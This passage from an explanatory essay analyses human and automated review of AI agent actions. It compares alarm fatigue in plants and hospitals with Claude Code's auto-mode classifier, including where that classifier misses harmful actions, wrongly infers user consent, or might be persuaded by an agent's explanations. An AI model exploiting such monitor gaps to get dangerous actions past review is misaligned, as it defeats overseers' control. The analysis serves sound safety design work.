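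Similar models have the same gap. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which Turan draws on, also simulates its tired reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the queue that forms when an AI passes cases to people, but assumes those people never make mistakes. It leaves fatigue to later research.

Experiments with control-room alarms give some support to the idea of a capacity. According to Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, students responded equally well to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but alarms began to queue at 20. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that for professional operators a queue formed at 30 alarms in ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. Thirty alarms at that speed take about 13 minutes, so the operators ran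 out of time. Slowing the alarms would help them. Turan's reviewer gets worse as the total number of items grows, however slowly they arrive, and would need a limit on the total instead.

### What a filter can and can't do

Suppose a team's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which two are dangerous. A filter forwards 90% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the safe ones to a person, and lets the rest run. On an average day the reviewer sees 1.8 dangerous actions and 20 safe ones, or about 22 in all. Dangerous actions make up about 8% of what the reviewer sees, compared with 0.2% without the filter. At a minute each, the reviews take 22 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours.

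The reviewer now has time to read each request and meets a dangerous one almost every day, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the total catch rate can never exceed 90%, because the reviewer never sees the other 10% of dangerous actions. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that the filter forwards, H₀ the reviewer's catch rate without the filter, and H₁ the reviewer's catch rate on the dangerous actions that the filter forwards. The filter raises the total catch rate only if

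s × H₁ > H₀.

The table applies this to a reviewer who would catch 60% of dangerous actions without a filter.

| What the filter forwards | Actions to review | Prevalence | Highest possible catch rate | Catch rate the reviewer needs for the filter to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 0.2% | 100% | – |
| 99% of dangerous, 10% of safe | 102 | 1.9% | 99% | Above 61% |
| 90% of dangerous, 2% of safe | 22 | 8.3% | 90% | Above 67% |
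| 70% of dangerous, 0.5% of safe | 6 | 22% | 70% | Above 86% |

A filter that forwards 90% of dangerous actions can't improve the catch rate of a reviewer who really catches 95% of them unaided. But a reviewer who catches 14% unaided will do better with the filter if they catch at least 16% of the dangerous actions it forwards. A team may also accept a slightly lower catch rate, since few teams can pay for 17 hours of reviewing a day.

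A team can't measure s until it has agreed on what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers might disagree less, but a filter's builder still has to choose whose standard to follow.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

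Chemical plants and refineries have worked on this problem for decades. Two of the main guides are ISA 18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide whose current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from both:

- In normal operation, each operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes.
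- When something goes wrong, it should produce no more than ten alarms in ten minutes.
- It should exceed that rate less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The first target is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, which is about ten minutes. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, 25 times the limit for an emergency. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a study of pipeline control rooms, also recommends at most one alarm a minute. It adds that operators respond faster and more accurately when the screen groups alarms by category instead of listing them in order of arrival.

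In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, sets a simpler test. Every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it out. If a signal requires no action from the operator, the system can log it. Many permission prompts would fail this test, because the user has no realistic reason to answer anything but "yes".

Plants have found the targets hard to meet in emergencies. Honeywell (2005), which makes control systems, surveyed 37 consoles. About a third met the target for normal operation, but only two came close to the one for emergencies. Removing an alarm that goes off needlessly every day is fairly easy, but one real fault can set off hundreds of correct alarms. Designers then need the system to recognise the situation and show only the alarms that help. Meeting every target shows only that operators have time to respond,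 not that they respond correctly.

### Hospitals that cut their alarms

Some hospitals have measured patient outcomes as well as how many alarms they removed. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that from less than 1% to 36% of patient monitor alarms needed any action. In one of the studies it reviewed, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to respond to the others.

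| Setting | Change | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology ward, Boston | Silenced minor alarms and widened limits | 87,823 a week before, 9,967 after | No reports of harm |
| Ward at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, New Hampshire | Monitored every patient, with alarms only for serious, lasting changes | About 4 per patient per day | Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Children's ward | Widened limits, added delays and stopped monitoring sooner | 180 per patient per day before, 40 after | No missed sudden deterioration |
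| Recovery room, randomised trial | Set the oxygen alarm at 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | 6% had low oxygen for over a minute, compared with 2% |

In Boston, staff turned the important mid-level alarms, called warnings, into "crisis" alarms, which a nurse had to answer every time. They silenced many of the warnings that stopped by themselves. Medical Xpress (2014) reports that noise on the ward fell from 90 to 72 decibels. Rizzo reports in *BMC Pilot Program Achieves 89% Alarm Reduction in Alarm Rates* that emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped fell by half. The programme covered one ward for six weeks, so the drop in emergency calls could easily be chance. A lack of incident reports is also weak evidence of safety, because staff can't report a problem that nobody noticed.

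The Dartmouth result is stronger because the researchers also followed other wards over the same period. Transfers to intensive care fell too, from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. According to Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*, lowering the oxygen threshold from 88% to 80% removed 88% of alarms, and waiting 15 seconds before sounding removed 71% of the rest. Together, these changes leave about 3.5% of the original alarms. But the hospital had also extended monitoring to every patient on the ward, so patients may have done better because of the monitoring and not the small number of alarms. APSF (2012) reports that when the hospital introduced the system elsewhere, outcomes improved on all the surgical units but not on the medical ones.

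The recovery-room trial shows the drawback of filtering. Nurses can't respond to a fall in oxygen if the monitor no longer sounds an alarm for it, just as the reviewer in the earlier example can't stop an action that the filter has let through. But whether a filter helps depends on what it replaces. Dartmouth used an even lower threshold and got better results, probably because its system added to the monitoring patients already had. The trial instead compared its lower threshold with a more sensitive alarm.

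Only five of the eight programmes that Paine and colleagues reviewed measured safety. Ten years later, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) still found little direct evidence on whether such programmes help nurses watch over patients or have lasting effects.

### Replacing routine approvals with an automated check

Claude Code's auto mode, the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 14, 2026, goes further than these filters because its classifier blocks or allows most risky actions and rarely asks anyone. With no reviewer behind the filter, the condition becomes s > H₀, meaning the classifier has to catch more than the user would have caught.

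The classifier probably protects most users better than permission prompts do. In Anthropic's experiment, it stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had already switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, so the realistic alternative to the classifier was often no check at all.

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the project's own code without a check by the classifier, since users can undo those edits. For other actions, the classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. In March, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut the rate to 0.4%, which means four needless blocks instead of 85 for every 1,000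 harmless actions. But the two stages together missed 17% of the real harmful actions in Anthropic's test, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. The user knows what the request meant, so asking them could help.

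Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. This fits the filtering condition, because such changes are few enough for someone to read each one carefully, and that person may well catch more than the classifier. But the advice depends on users noticing in advance that a change is high-stakes and switching modes. A team can make this more reliable by adding production changes to the actions that the classifier must always refuse, so that a person has to run the command or deliberately leave auto mode.

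### Who checks the filter?

People can become complacent about a filter that is nearly always right, as they can with any other reliable machine. Conklin and colleagues warn that the more their proposed system for submarine crews handles by itself, the more it may train operators to approve the rest without thinking. The risk could also move to the filter itself, where nobody can audit it. They propose recording every item the system hides and regularly sending people a sample.

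Random sampling would find very few dangerous actions, though. In the filtering example, about 978 actions a day run without review, and on average 0.2 of them are dangerous. That is a rate of 0.02%, a tenth of what it was before filtering. A reviewer who checked 20 of these a day without error would find a dangerous one about every eight months. A team will learn much more by testing the filter on known dangerous actions, as Anthropic did, or by sampling the actions it nearly forwarded.

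Users may also watch the agent less closely once they know a classifier is checking it. Anthropic's experiment compared answers to the same commands, so it didn't measure this. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may have spent the past hour on something else. That request probably deserves more attention than an ordinary prompt, but the user first has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

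### If nobody answers

If an agent running unattended reaches the same limit, Claude Code ends the run. This is a safe default, a protective action that happens automatically if no reviewer responds. The invoice office from earlier sections has the opposite default, because the bank pays every invoice the clerk hasn't reached by four o'clock.

A pause is worthwhile when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that continuing does harm, L is the size of that harm and C is the cost of pausing. Suppose that one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and that holding one overnight costs $2 in staff time and annoyed suppliers. Paying a $10,000 invoice unread then risks an average of $10, so the office should hold it. Paying a $500 invoice unread risks 50 cents, so the office should let it go. The break-even point is $2,000.

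This assumes that the clerk catches every fraud the next morning. If the clerk catches only a share h, holding an invoice prevents an average loss of p × L × h. At a catch rate of 70%, the break-even point rises to about $2,900. With a clerk as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would be about $14,700. Holding invoices also doesn't give the clerk more time to read them, so an overloaded office would still have to hire someone or accept more risk.

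Before the default takes effect, a system can alert someone else. PSQH's *Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in the Inpatient Population* describes a hospital system in which an alarm first pages the patient's own nurse. If the problem continues for two minutes, the system pages a second nurse and the nurse on duty as backup. McGrath (2023) reports that more than 99% of alarm conditions at Dartmouth ended before that point, so the backup took little of the other nurses' time.

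How long to wait for a reviewer depends on how much damage can happen in the meantime. OpenAI's rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false before they pause the activity, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. An irreversible action should therefore not start until a reviewer answers. Work that is easy to undo can continue while the system looks for a reviewer.

Too many requests can also trigger a default. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a control layer outside the AI agent that decides which of the agent's actions go to a person. The agent's mandate sets a rate for these referrals, and if they exceed it, the agent loses some of its permissions or its actions need a second approver. Removing permissions reduces the reviewers' work, but requiring a second approver adds to it and makes sense only if someone has time to spare.

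### When stopping is dangerous

Some activities can't safely stop at once. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a patient on a ventilator has to keep breathing. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. Designers should include such damage in C. If interrupting the move has a 5% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, a pause costs $5,000 on average, plus the cost of the delay.

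The protective action then has to be something other than an immediate halt, such as having the agent finish the current batch of records and then wait, or restore the last complete copy. Someone has to design and test these stopping points beforehand, because a person woken at night by an alert can't invent one in time.

Needless stops also weaken protection over time, because people who meet too many of them turn it off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false, and nurses ignored alarms or turned them off when they shouldn't have. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

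A stricter default can protect less if more users disable it. Suppose dangerous actions are equally common among all users. A default that would stop 90% of dangerous actions, but that annoys 30% of users so much that they disable it, stops 63%. A milder default that would stop 75%, and that only 5% of users disable, stops about 71%.

Organisations can also limit how far and for how long people loosen a protection. At Dartmouth, nurses could adjust the alarm limits by up to 10%, and larger changes needed a doctor's order. Control rooms let an operator "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a fixed time, after which it comes back by itself. Similarly, if a programmer switches off permission prompts for one urgent job, the prompts could return after an hour unless the programmer asks to keep them off.
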